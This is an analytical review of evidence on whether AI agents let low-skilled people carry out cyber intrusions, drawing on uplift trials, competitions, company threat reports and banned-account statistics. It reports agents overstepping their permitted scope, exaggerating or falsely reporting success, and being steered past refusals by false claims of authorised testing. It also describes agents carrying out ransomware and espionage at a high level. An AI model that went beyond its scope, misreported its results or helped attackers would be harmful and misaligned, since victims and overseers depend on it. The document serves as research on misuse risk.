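The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it rarely refused authorised security work. It is weaker than the frontier models, some of which have completed AISI's 32-step range without human direction. A stronger agent might have reached the internal network alone, leaving people less to add. However, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users of such models thought using them might still require significant human expertise.

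Even these trained people supervised their agents loosely. Three quarters of the agent users went outside the permitted scope at least once, although four of them accounted for 87% of the 505 out-of-scope actions. In one case, the agent listed a forbidden network as a possible next step, the participant selected it, and the agent treated the choice as permission. A criminal wouldn't care about staying in scope, but unplanned scanning gives defenders more activity to notice.

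Yu and colleagues sorted participants into four levels of experience but did not report results for each level. Thirteen of the 20 pairs had at least sustained, independent testing experience. Only one pair was at the lowest level, and even that level required practical project work. The study shows how much an agent can help people with training, but not whether a beginner using one could match them.

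### What the testers contributed

All 20 agent users began by handing the whole task to the agent, but all of them later intervened. Yu and colleagues identified 1,131 interventions from logs and screen recordings, with a median of 44 per person and a range of 8 to 182. They classified each intervention by its purpose (some had more than one) and by whether the agent then changed direction.

| Type of intervention | Number | Share of all interventions | Followed by a change of direction |
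|---|---|---|---|
| Steering: choosing a target, method or next step | 544 | 48% | 45% |
| Constraining: setting limits or stopping the agent | 243 | 21% | 46% |
| Informing: supplying facts or results | 196 | 17% | 26% |
| Approving: accepting what the agent proposed | 193 | 17% | 16% |
| Checking: asking for an explanation or verification | 146 | 13% | 18% |
| Correcting: pointing out an error | 40 | 4% | 20% |

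A beginner could have made many of these interventions. Approving a proposal takes no expertise, and more than half of all interventions came when the agent had stopped and was waiting for an answer. In 65% of cases, the agent then continued on the same path. People pointed out errors only 40 times, or twice each on average, though they may have missed other errors.

Some of the most valuable interventions required persistence more than technical knowledge. One participant's agent reported that it had tried every route and failed to gain control of a machine. The participant told it to look more widely, and it found another way in and reached internal systems. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped. A beginner could learn to tell an agent to keep looking, and a scaffold could send that message automatically.

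Other interventions depended on experience. One tester noticed that an attack was taking longer than it should and asked the agent to investigate. The agent found the problem, changed its approach and eventually gained full control of an internal machine. Another tester moved the agent from a web application where it had stalled to one that offered a way into the network. The unaided agent had stayed with the first application. A beginner might have guessed right, but would have been less able to judge when to give up on an application.

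People with expertise also found routes that the agent didn't. Of the 13 agent users who reached internal systems, 12 got in through the same application. Two people without AI got in through a network gateway instead. Only one agent user tried the gateway, by explicitly telling the agent to use it, and the attempt failed.

People who intervened more also scored higher (a rank correlation of 0.70). The interventions may not have caused the higher scores, because someone who gets further into a network has more decisions to make. Of two people who each used about 500 million tokens, one intervened 14 times and scored 12, while the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. But a third person scored 126 with 27 interventions and about three times as many tokens, so extra computation may partly replace a user's attention. On its own ranges, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to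 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and noted that the operator needed no particular technical sophistication to do this.

Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience. Of the 159 who had used language models for this work in the past year, only 9% relied mainly on a chat interface. Sixty usually gave the agent a whole goal, and 46 of those still had to intervene. Asked to imagine AI that could do all the technical work, 85% of all respondents still wanted a person involved, most commonly to control risk and keep the agent within safe limits. Criminals have no duty to protect their targets, so they would lack one of the professionals' reasons for staying involved. The respondents were volunteers, and about 96% of the responses came from internet addresses in mainland China, so practice elsewhere may differ.

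### What novices did with chat assistance

Trials with less experienced people have mostly used chatbots. In the RAND trial that found no significant benefit from chatbots, Aguirre and colleagues divided the 157 participants into novices and people with more technical backgrounds. On the easiest of three attack sequences, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for the technical group. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that the chatbot helped them more with starting an attack than with completing it. Half of the people with AI had requests refused. A biology trial with 153 novices, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, likewise found no significant difference in how many completed the full workflow.

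A smaller experiment did find a benefit. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues had 38 novices make 101 attempts at eight simple attack tasks. Those who received AI-written code completed about 0.9 more steps on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). Among people who worked under both conditions, weaker performers closed 47% of the gap to the best performers. Some of that could be regression to the mean, since people who do badly on one task through bad luck tend to do better on the next. A separate task-by-task analysis found no significant effect, although it had only eight tasks to compare.

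Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, observed how people used a chat assistant at a 24-hour university hacking competition. Of the 95 entrants, 41 took part in the study, and 22 of those had little or no experience of such challenges. Among people with little experience of either hacking or AI, 85% solved at most one challenge, while 91% of those who knew little about hacking but more about AI solved several. Skill with AI may therefore partly replace skill at hacking. But Tang and colleagues measured skill with AI by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI's help, so their measure also reflects security experience.

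Many participants added very little to what the assistant told them. They typically ran a suggested command and pasted back the result within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and described users as an interface between the AI and the computer, and an agent does that job faster. Weaker participants often resubmitted the same challenge hoping for a better answer, which worked 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' attempts overall. One person with no experience did much better by asking the assistant to explain unfamiliar ideas and using the explanations in the next request.

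During the competition, Tang and colleagues gave the same 17 new challenges to agents running the Claude models that participants could use in chat. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost about $95. Claude Code scored 4,600 and would have come third.

This is one of the closest published comparisons of chat with agents, and it suggests that people were limiting the models' performance. Sperisen and colleagues similarly found that Claude Code solved the challenges that most of RAND's participants had failed to solve, although it used newer models than those participants had. In both studies, researchers set up and ran the agents. Tang and colleagues also put the challenges into a standard format beforehand and allowed up to three attempts at each. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some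 non-technical users may find installing Claude Code daunting, though a chatbot can help them.

### One beginner with an agent framework

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one student who had never done penetration testing. Over almost a year, she learned to use a free agent framework called CAI, practised on beginners' challenges, and then tried five challenges from an Austrian national competition. The researchers compared her results with those of earlier entrants who answered a survey.

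She solved four of the five. She took about half as long on two of them as the average respondent who had solved them. She was slightly slower on the third and much slower on the fourth, a beginners' challenge that took her seven hours, compared with an average of 1.8. The agent could not use a debugging tool properly on that one, so she had to do a calculation by hand. She needed more attempts than average every time. She gave up on the fifth after 20 attempts and ten hours, whereas an expert in the survey had solved it at the first attempt in an hour.

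One case can show that a newcomer to hacking can solve such challenges with an agent, but it is little evidence of how many others could. This student had spent about six years operating and engineering computer systems, and nobody knows how many of the five challenges she would have solved without the agent. She was also one of the paper's two authors. As few as four survey respondents had tried some of the challenges, and respondents reported their own times. The models she used, mostly Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, so a similar student might do much better today.

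### What competition records add

Competitions include far more people than trials do, but organisers usually don't record how entrants use AI. In *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the organisers of picoCTF, a hacking competition for students, analysed six years of results. Typically, 20% to 26% of active first-time entrants solved at least one hard challenge, but in 2026 nearly half did. The organisers found no sign that the challenges had become easier or that answers had leaked, and they consider AI the most likely cause.

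First-time entrants still didn't perform like the leading teams. The top 50 teams solved every challenge and tied on points, while the field as a whole solved only about 18% of the hard ones. Because the leaders reached the maximum score, the results don't measure how much more they could have done with AI.

Some entrants also failed to check their agents' work. Kearns and colleagues received messages from people whose agents had found fake answers online and submitted them as real. Some protested against being disqualified, and others asked the organisers to have the fake answers removed. The competition's system rejected the fake answers automatically, but an intruder has no such system to catch an agent's false results.

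Two articles about another competition, NeuroGrid, point to opposite conclusions about which teams gained most from AI. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. This suggests that weaker teams gained most. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) used the same results to report large productivity gains for experienced teams but weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. As with the absolute and relative gaps, which group appears to gain more can depend on the measure.

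Neither reading shows how much the agents helped, because teams chose whether to use them. If skilled teams are more likely to adopt agents, comparing users with non-users will make the agents look more helpful than they are. At a later Hack The Box event, 33 of the 54 teams that had registered agents finished in the top 100, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*.

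### The missing experiment

A trial could settle whether novices with agents perform like skilled people if it recruited both true novices and experts and had each person work without AI, with a chat assistant or with a frontier agent. Existing studies have covered parts of this design.

| | No AI | Chat assistance | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Aguirre and colleagues; Che and colleagues | Aguirre and colleagues; Tang and colleagues | Schachner and Wachter (one person with IT experience) |
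| People with technical or security training | Aguirre and colleagues; Yu and colleagues | Aguirre and colleagues; Tang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues (weaker model) |

Results from different cells are hard to compare because the tasks and models differ. Research on reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code, has come closer to using the same tasks throughout. Basque and colleagues studied how 48 novices and experts worked with language models on two reverse engineering tasks. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) later gave the same tasks to agents working alone, and three models understood the programs about as well as the best human analysts. Nobody has yet reported how novices do on those tasks when they direct the agents.

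In the missing trial, the novices should have no background in security or in running computer systems, which would exclude Schachner and Wachter's student. The chat and agent groups should use the same model, so that the only difference is whether it can act. Refusals would have to be rare, or at least equally common in both groups. Everyone would get the same one-sentence goal on the same defended network. Participants would say when they thought they had succeeded, and the researchers would check, to measure how often novices believe false reports of success. Half of each AI group could practise beforehand, because Tang and colleagues' results suggest that experience with AI matters. The agent should also work alone many times, because Yu and colleagues' single run left much uncertain.

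*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends observing participants directly and recording their individual backgrounds, and it warns that small studies can miss important ways in which people and AI interact. The same advice applies to studies of agents, where researchers could log each intervention to see whether novices stop agents too early, approve bad plans or leave the agents to work alone.

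The number of participants a study needs depends on which gap it measures. Suppose 10% of novices would complete the intrusion with chat and 30% with an agent. A study of the absolute gap would need about 60 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Now suppose agents also raised experts' success from 40% to 80%. Experts would have gained 20 points more than novices, widening the relative gap. A study would need about 140 people in each of four groups to have the same chance of detecting that.

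The smaller version would need 120 people, fewer than RAND has already recruited for a trial with chatbots. Paying participants about $150 each, as Yu and colleagues did, would cost $18,000. Tokens for the 60 agent users would cost about $400 a person, or $24,000 in total, if each person used as many as the median tester did and the price per token matched that of AISI's runs with Opus 4.6. Staff and a defended network would cost more, but a government institute or a large AI company could easily afford to compare novices using chat with novices using agents.

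## How skilled were the people behind documented AI-run intrusions?

Records of real intrusions could show whether people without security training are already using agents to break into organisations. But investigators usually know much more about what happened on a victim's machines than about the person responsible. They have to infer that person's skill from the tools, the mistakes and any files the person failed to hide.

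### Chatbot cases and the first agent-run extortion

Police and courts are in the best position to document skill, because they can seize devices and question suspects. Two early cases from Japan involved chatbots. In October 2024, the Tokyo District Court convicted a 25-year-old man who had never worked in computing of using chatbots to create ransomware. Police did not find that he had harmed anyone with it. In February 2025, Tokyo police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 on suspicion of using stolen logins to take out mobile phone contracts in other people's names. According to the police, the boys had used ChatGPT to improve their program. Their alleged fraud had victims, but the stolen logins already gave them much of what they needed to commit it.

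Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described an early case of extortion with an agent, in which one criminal used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The demands sometimes exceeded $500,000. The agent searched networks, collected passwords and helped decide what to steal and how much to demand. The criminal had given it a file of preferred attack methods, which suggests some earlier experience. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) adds that these intrusions started from already compromised remote-access connections and that people stayed closely involved in directing the work.

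The August report also described a British ransomware seller who charged $400 to $1,200 for software they apparently could not have written without Claude. They had only basic coding skills and relied on Claude for the encryption and the code that hides the program from security software. This is good evidence that AI can supply programming skill, but the seller did not have to break into anything. The buyers still had to get the software onto a victim's machines.

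### A Chinese espionage group and the 80 to 90% figure

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the espionage campaign that later received the highest risk score in Guru and colleagues' study. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. A framework connected Claude Code to the group's security tools and split each attack into small tasks for sub-agents. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences.

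A person began each attack by entering a target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for a weakness and wrote code to exploit it. A person reviewed the findings and decided whether to go ahead. After the break-in, Claude collected passwords, tried them on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. People approved using the passwords to move further into the network and decided which data to take.

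Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Its report gives two examples. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. Even with the longest human time and the shortest AI time, the operator's share of the total time is only about 14% in each example.

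The share of time a person spends on an attack doesn't show how much skill that time requires. An operator may approve an exploit in two minutes because they have years of experience judging exploits. The examples also leave out the work of building the framework. Anthropic calls the group well resourced and professionally coordinated, and found signs that it passed its access to other teams once it had met its first intelligence goals. The case therefore shows how an agent can help people who already have skill and an organisation behind them.

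The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Claude often exaggerated its results, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it reported, which a beginner would have done less well.

Outsiders soon criticised the report for naming no victims and listing no technical indicators, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other defenders could compare with their own records. Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, told Ars Technica he did not believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. The AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of promoting "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated. The lack of indicators is the stronger objection, because readers had to take Anthropic's word for what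 happened. Tentler's doubt is weaker now that agents have completed long attacks on test networks, though those tests can't confirm what happened in 2025.

### The FortiGate break-ins

The best evidence about a low-skilled attacker comes from Amazon's security team. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker seems to have wanted money and had no known state backing.

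Getting into the firewalls took little skill. Their owners had left the login pages open to the internet and protected them only with weak or reused passwords, so the attacker did not need to exploit a software flaw. The attacker then used passwords and network details stored in the firewalls' settings to get further into the networks. At several organisations, the attacker gained control of Active Directory, the Windows system that manages user accounts, and copied all the credentials it stored. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which extortionists often do before encrypting a victim's data, but AWS does not report that any encryption followed.

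AWS rates the attacker's own ability as low to medium because the attacker could run standard hacking tools and automate routine tasks, but could not debug a failed exploit or find another route when the usual ones were closed. The attacker's notes recorded repeated failures against machines that were patched or had the necessary connections closed. The attacker usually moved on from well-defended networks to easier ones.

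The attacker used AI at every stage, relying on at least two commercial services to write attack plans, commands and a large collection of tools. In one case, the attacker gave an AI service the full layout of a victim's network, along with working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach more systems. AWS writes that a toolkit of this size would normally suggest a well-resourced development team. But the tools were crude and failed in situations their author had not anticipated.

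In this case, the AI mostly helped through chat and left the troubleshooting to the attacker, who failed at it. An agent that read its own error messages might have got past some of those failures, though it could not have reopened a closed connection or removed a patch. The case shows that a person of modest ability could do serious damage with AI even without handing over the troubleshooting, though much depended on the victims' poor security.

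### The people in Anthropic's September 2026 report

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several more attackers, though its cases are notable rather than typical. The attackers in its cyber cases used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its stronger Fable and Mythos models. They differed widely in what they could probably have done without AI.

In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the attacker broke into at least 14. The stolen data included party donor and member records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and about 140,000 records from a campaign management platform, some of which listed people's political opinions. The attacker then built a search engine that combined this data with tens of millions of records from earlier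 leaks, so that anyone could look up the targeted movement's supporters by name.

Agents did much of the reconnaissance, reviewed code and checked one another's findings. The attacker also used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. One person achieved all this, and no other case in the report fits as well with the view that agents supply missing skill. Anthropic presents it as an example of AI turning "low-level 'hacktivists'" into serious threats.

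Anthropic doesn't describe the hacktivist's education, job or earlier attacks. The attacker had a purpose-built scanner, hid activity among other customers' traffic and tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back. An experienced programmer might have thought of these things, or Claude might have suggested them. We can't tell which from Anthropic's account, so we can't tell how much skill AI added.

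According to Anthropic, at least two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage operation were undergraduates in Changsha, studying in a school of computer and communication engineering. One had been an intern at the security company Sangfor and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another security company, QiAnXin. They were young, but they had technical training that a beginner lacks.

The students' group targeted about fifty organisations. It stole student data from an education technology company, entered a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names, telephone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Its most advanced work was research into new software flaws. It set up agents to take apart the software of security products, guess where the flaws were, write exploits and test them on copies in the group's laboratory. One such process found more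 than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Thirteen other agents collected public documents on a schedule, unsupervised. The students did more of the work themselves when breaking into networks, and they concentrated on victims in China.

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. Anthropic suspects that several groups of attackers it banned were affiliates. One French-speaking operator used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords that developers had left in the code. Those passwords and others from a parallel search gave the operator access in most of their confirmed breaches. The operator also ran a shop for stolen payment cards.

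After breaking into a software company, another affiliate stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attackers then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. In a separate breach, an attacker went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Operators often set a general goal and left the agent to work out how the victim's systems were arranged. According to Anthropic, the operators may not have understood each system themselves.

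That replaced real skill, since finding one's way around an unfamiliar network used to take an experienced intruder. The affiliates still knew how to find passwords in bulk, choose data that would put pressure on a victim, and sell what they had stolen. Some were careless about hiding. The app-searching operator, for example, exposed a server address and several access tokens. Such carelessness doesn't necessarily mean a lack of technical ability. One attacker claimed to have been paid $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted.

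Anthropic links its most clearly professional case to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state espionage group. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. They had their own malware for Windows computers and a kit for attacking mobile phones. They also compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests.

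Agents registered the group's web domains, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. When a security product detected the group's malware, agents altered and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. Human operators made each targeting decision and revised the agents' instructions when a process needed improving. The group obtained more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. The agents saved the operators a great deal of labour, but there is no reason to think the operators lacked skill.

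Anthropic points out that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious compromises in its report, so more autonomy did not always mean more harm. Autonomy matters for the skill barrier mainly when the person could not have directed the steps.

### JadePuffer

In late June 2026, an AI agent attacked an organisation's database server, destroyed data and left a ransom note. Michael Clark, who directs threat research at the security company Sysdig, describes the attack in *JADEPUFFER* (2026) as the first documented case of ransomware run from end to end by a language model. Sysdig named the unknown operator JadePuffer.

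The agent got into a first machine through a published flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and searched it for passwords and keys. It then attacked a separate server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and then deleted whole databases. In total it ran more than 600 distinct pieces of code. When an account it had created failed to log in, it identified a likely cause and sent a corrected version 31 seconds later. When a rule on the server blocked it from deleting a database, its next attempt dealt with that specific rule.

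The operator of the FortiGate campaign could not do this kind of troubleshooting five months earlier. Clark cites the speed of these repairs and the explanatory comments throughout the code as evidence that no person was at the keyboard. The agent also responded sensibly to text that someone had planted for an intruder to read. The real target was the production server, and the planted text suggests that the first machine was a decoy.

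HSToday's *The 'First' AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* quotes Clark as saying that a person set up the operation, provided its servers and chose the victim. Sysdig did not see the agent find the password to the production database, and Clark later said that someone had obtained it in an earlier compromise and supplied it. CyberScoop (2026) also reports that the agent did not carry out every step.

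Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, thinks a person still directed the model and looked "distinctly unskilled" (quoted in Scholes, 2026, *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)*). The agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved it or sent it anywhere, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is the standard example in Bitcoin's documentation, but it also belongs to a real wallet. Clark cannot tell whether the operator controlled that wallet or the model repeated an address from its training data.

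An experienced extortionist would normally have checked both. But a skilled person who left the agent unsupervised could have missed the same mistakes, or may not have cared about payment. The attack did succeed as sabotage, and Sysdig has since reported that JadePuffer deployed ransomware built to destroy AI models, which suggests that damage, rather than the extortion that failed, may have been the aim.

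Clark's evidence about the operator does not establish his conclusion that running ransomware now takes only the money to run an agent. Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions or how the operator had configured it. A one-sentence request for a ransomware attack would support Clark's conclusion, but the agent may have followed a detailed plan by an experienced intruder, in which case JadePuffer automated an attack that its operator could already carry out. Either kind of instruction could have produced much of the code that Sysdig recorded.

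### The autumn 2026 cases

Reports of agent-run attacks became more frequent in autumn 2026, but most give less detail about the people behind them. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a ransomware attack investigated by the security company Bitdefender, which published its findings on 3 November. A person carried out some parts of the attack manually, and an agent ran others.

Google Threat Intelligence Group announced a more autonomous case on 16 November in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Google calls the system "exploit_agent", and Otto describes how it works in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026). The system watches for security updates to widely used software and compares the code before and after each one to infer which flaw the update fixes. It then writes an exploit and runs it against organisations that have not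 yet updated. Google believes no person took part in any stage of the intrusion. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

Google did not name a group or a state, but inferred from comments in the code that the operators spoke Russian. Designing a system like this would once have required an expert in software flaws, and may still, but running it may be much easier. One of its files contained an instruction to enter the access keys for AI services in that file rather than in a chat. This suggests that the designer expected other people to use the system, although an AI model could also have written that line unprompted. If the system spreads, its builders' skill will be weak evidence of its users' skill.

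On 26 November, the head of Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre said that four of the first five confirmed attacks with AI agents in the country had succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those three succeeded, without causing major disruption. Nobody knows who the attackers were.

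The four successes in five reported cases are not enough to estimate how often agents succeed, because the victims came forward voluntarily and many failed attacks probably went unreported. In an earlier notice, the Swiss agency said the agents got in every time, and neither the notice nor the interview explains the difference. The agency says such agents often look for known weaknesses that organisations have not fixed. The cases confirm that agents can break into important organisations, but they contain no evidence about how skilled the people using the agents were.

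### How far to trust company threat reports

Most of these accounts come from companies that sell AI models or security products. An AI company gains prestige when its model looks powerful, even in a story about misuse, and a security company gains customers when people fear attacks. Both also get attention for being first. In November 2025, Anthropic believed it had documented the first large-scale attack carried out mostly without human intervention. In July 2026, Sysdig announced the first ransomware operation that a model ran from end to end, and that November Google announced the first attack with no human at any stage. All three claims can be right because each company used a different definition.

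AWS published internet addresses that the FortiGate attacker used, and Anthropic included technical indicators for several cases in September 2026, which it had not done for the Chinese campaign a year earlier. Microsoft separately described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributes to the Russian group. This evidence makes it more likely that the attacks took place as reported, but it doesn't confirm how much of the work the AI did, because usually only the AI company has the full record of requests and replies.

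Companies also see different parts of an operation. Anthropic can see what people ask Claude but not what they ask other models or do by hand, so it may miss some of the human work. Sysdig saw the code that reached the victim's machines but not the conversation that produced it. Some claims come from the attackers. The ShinyHunters affiliates said they could control an energy company's car chargers in customers' homes, and JadePuffer's agent wrote that it had backed up the stolen data, a claim Sysdig could not confirm.

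How investigators find cases affects how skilled attackers appear. AWS learned so much about the FortiGate attacker because that person left plans, stolen passwords and source code unencrypted on a public server. The security company CloudSEK found another operator's entire working folder open to the internet. Careful attackers rarely make such mistakes, so public cases probably overrepresent careless ones, who may also be less skilled. Anthropic selects its most notable cases, which skews the picture the other way because the people in them are likely to have been unusually capable or ambitious. Counting published cases therefore cannot show what share of attackers are beginners.

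Companies are also more reliable about the tools used in an intrusion than about the people behind it, although AWS made its skill rating credible by listing what the attacker repeatedly failed to do.

### Has an unskilled person completed a serious intrusion?

The table sorts the cases by what is known about the operator's skill and by how much of the attack AI carried out. Some placements are judgement calls because several operations combined different ways of working.

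| Operator's own skill | AI mainly wrote code or plans | Agent acted under close direction | Agent did most of the work with little direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Tokyo ransomware author; British ransomware seller | – | – |
| Low to medium | FortiGate attacker | – | – |
| Trained or experienced | – | Changsha students' intrusions | ShinyHunters affiliates |
| State-backed professionals | – | Russian espionage group | GTG-1002 |
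| Not established | Japanese teenagers | August 2025 extortionist; 3AM attackers | Lone hacktivist; JadePuffer; exploit_agent; Swiss attacks |

None of these cases clearly shows a person without relevant skill using an agent to complete a serious intrusion. The two people with the least documented skill used AI to write software, and neither is known to have broken into anything. Where an agent did most of the work, the operators were experienced or unidentified. JadePuffer would be the first clear example if Walton is right about the operator, and the hacktivist case would be another if the hacktivist had little training.

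Whether these cases show AI helping unskilled attackers depends on whether "unskilled" includes people who know some basics. The FortiGate attacker could use ordinary hacking tools but was well below professional standard, and still took complete sets of credentials from several organisations. AI clearly helped this person cause serious harm. No public case documents a total beginner doing comparable harm.

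Proving how skilled an operator was would require two kinds of record, which different organisations usually hold. An AI company may have every message between the operator and the agent without knowing who the operator is, while the police may know the operator's name, education and job but have only part of the conversation. Together, the records would show whether the operator chose the method or merely asked for a result, who noticed the agent's mistakes, and whether an expert had supplied the scaffold or a stolen password. The victim would also have to confirm what the agent achieved.

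Such records survived in the CloudSEK case, where investigators recovered the operator's typed prompts from the agents' session logs, along with records of more than 12,000 unauthorised administrator accounts on WordPress sites. The operator had turned off every safety approval and directed several coding agents by text message. The prompts included a reusable Chinese template that falsely presented the attacks as authorised security tests. Such a template is easy to copy, so its use is weak evidence of how skilled the operator was. The operator's other messages could be better evidence, particularly those sent when an agent failed.

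It would also help to know what the person had tried before. If someone had failed to break into similar networks with a chatbot, then succeeded with an agent and no new training, that would be strong evidence that the agent supplied the missing skill. Investigators should also look for the agent's failures against other victims, because one success in a thousand attempts on poorly defended networks would be weaker evidence of the agent's skill than one in two. If police seized a beginner's computer with the agent's logs intact, they could learn nearly all of this.

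## Are more people now carrying out attacks?

Published cases cannot show what share of attackers are beginners, but statistics on large numbers of attackers or victims might. If agents have lowered the skill barrier, more people should be carrying out attacks, and the harm should be growing unless defenders have improved just as fast. Anthropic's study of banned accounts comes closest to a count of attackers. Most other statistics measure software flaws, breaches or money, so they are less direct evidence of how many people are carrying out attacks.

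### The 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues studied accounts that Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators had found. The researchers kept 832 accounts that the company banned in the year to March 2026 and that had enough detail to match to the ATT&CK catalogue. This gave them 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

The study probably misses people who asked a few vague questions and gave up, and anyone whose requests looked like ordinary programming. It also misses attackers who used only other companies' models.

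| What the account used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Writing malicious software | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's security software | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of these uses involve writing code, which a person can do before attacking anyone. Lateral movement, which usually requires decisions inside a live network, made up only 0.7% of the observations.

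Attackers' use of AI moved slightly towards the later stages of an attack. From the first half of the year to the second, its use for finding accounts inside a compromised network rose 8.9%, and its use for copying data out automatically rose 6.2%. Its use for developing attack tools fell 12%. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving towards riskier work without becoming more skilled, but they also report that the emphasis on early stages stayed stable throughout the year.

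The median account used AI for 16 techniques in both halves. Guru and colleagues write that this breadth might have indicated a well-resourced group five years ago. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. That small difference is some of the study's best evidence that AI compensates for missing skill. However, someone who asks a model for help with 16 techniques may not get all of them to work, and there is no comparable figure for low-skilled attackers before AI.

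### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues calculated their risk score by adding together the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the impact. Security specialists often multiply threat, vulnerability and impact instead, which gives zero if any factor is missing. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed.

The researchers chose addition because multiplication would give a score of zero to someone who clearly intends harm and gets working malware from a model, but is not known to have used it. Under addition, that person still gets a substantial score, so defenders can pay attention to them. The researchers acknowledge a drawback: the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. A high-scoring account may belong to someone who never broke into anything.

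This matters for the study's most striking result, the rise in accounts rated medium risk or higher from 33.5% to 56.1%. If the two halves contained similar numbers of accounts, the change is far too large to be chance. But the share can rise without any increase in the number of dangerous attackers. Suppose the first half had 415 accounts, of which 139 were medium risk or higher and 276 were low risk. If the second half also had 139 accounts at medium risk or higher but only 109 at low risk, the share would reach 56%. That could happen if low-risk users switched to other models, or if investigators recorded more detail about serious cases.

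The scoring formula may also account for part of the link between lateral movement and high scores. The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. But they also write that their scoring gives the highest weight to techniques of this kind.

The researchers guarded against this problem when they tested technical sophistication, which is part of the score, by removing it before calculating its correlation with the rest. The correlation was weak, at 0.28. This might suggest that an attacker's own skill doesn't largely determine how dangerous they are, but the correlation could also be weak if skill mattered a great deal. A skilled attacker may cause more damage but need less from the model, and so score lower on the model's contribution. These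 two effects would partly cancel out.

### Why chat and agent users look alike

The similar risk scores of chat and agent users seem to conflict with the view that agents removed a barrier that chat left in place, but the similarity may result from how accounts entered the study. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a chatbot and 1,000 try to misuse an agent. Ten of the chat users and 100 of the agent users get far enough for Anthropic to ban them and describe their activity in detail. The two groups could have identical average scores, because everyone in them had to do something serious to be included. The interface would then appear irrelevant, even though the agent made people ten times as likely to become a threat.

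Eighty percent of the accounts used Claude Code, which would fit this explanation but would fit equally well if most attackers were programmers who liked a programming tool. To distinguish between these explanations, Anthropic would need to know how many people tried malicious work through each interface and how far they got, including those who gave up.

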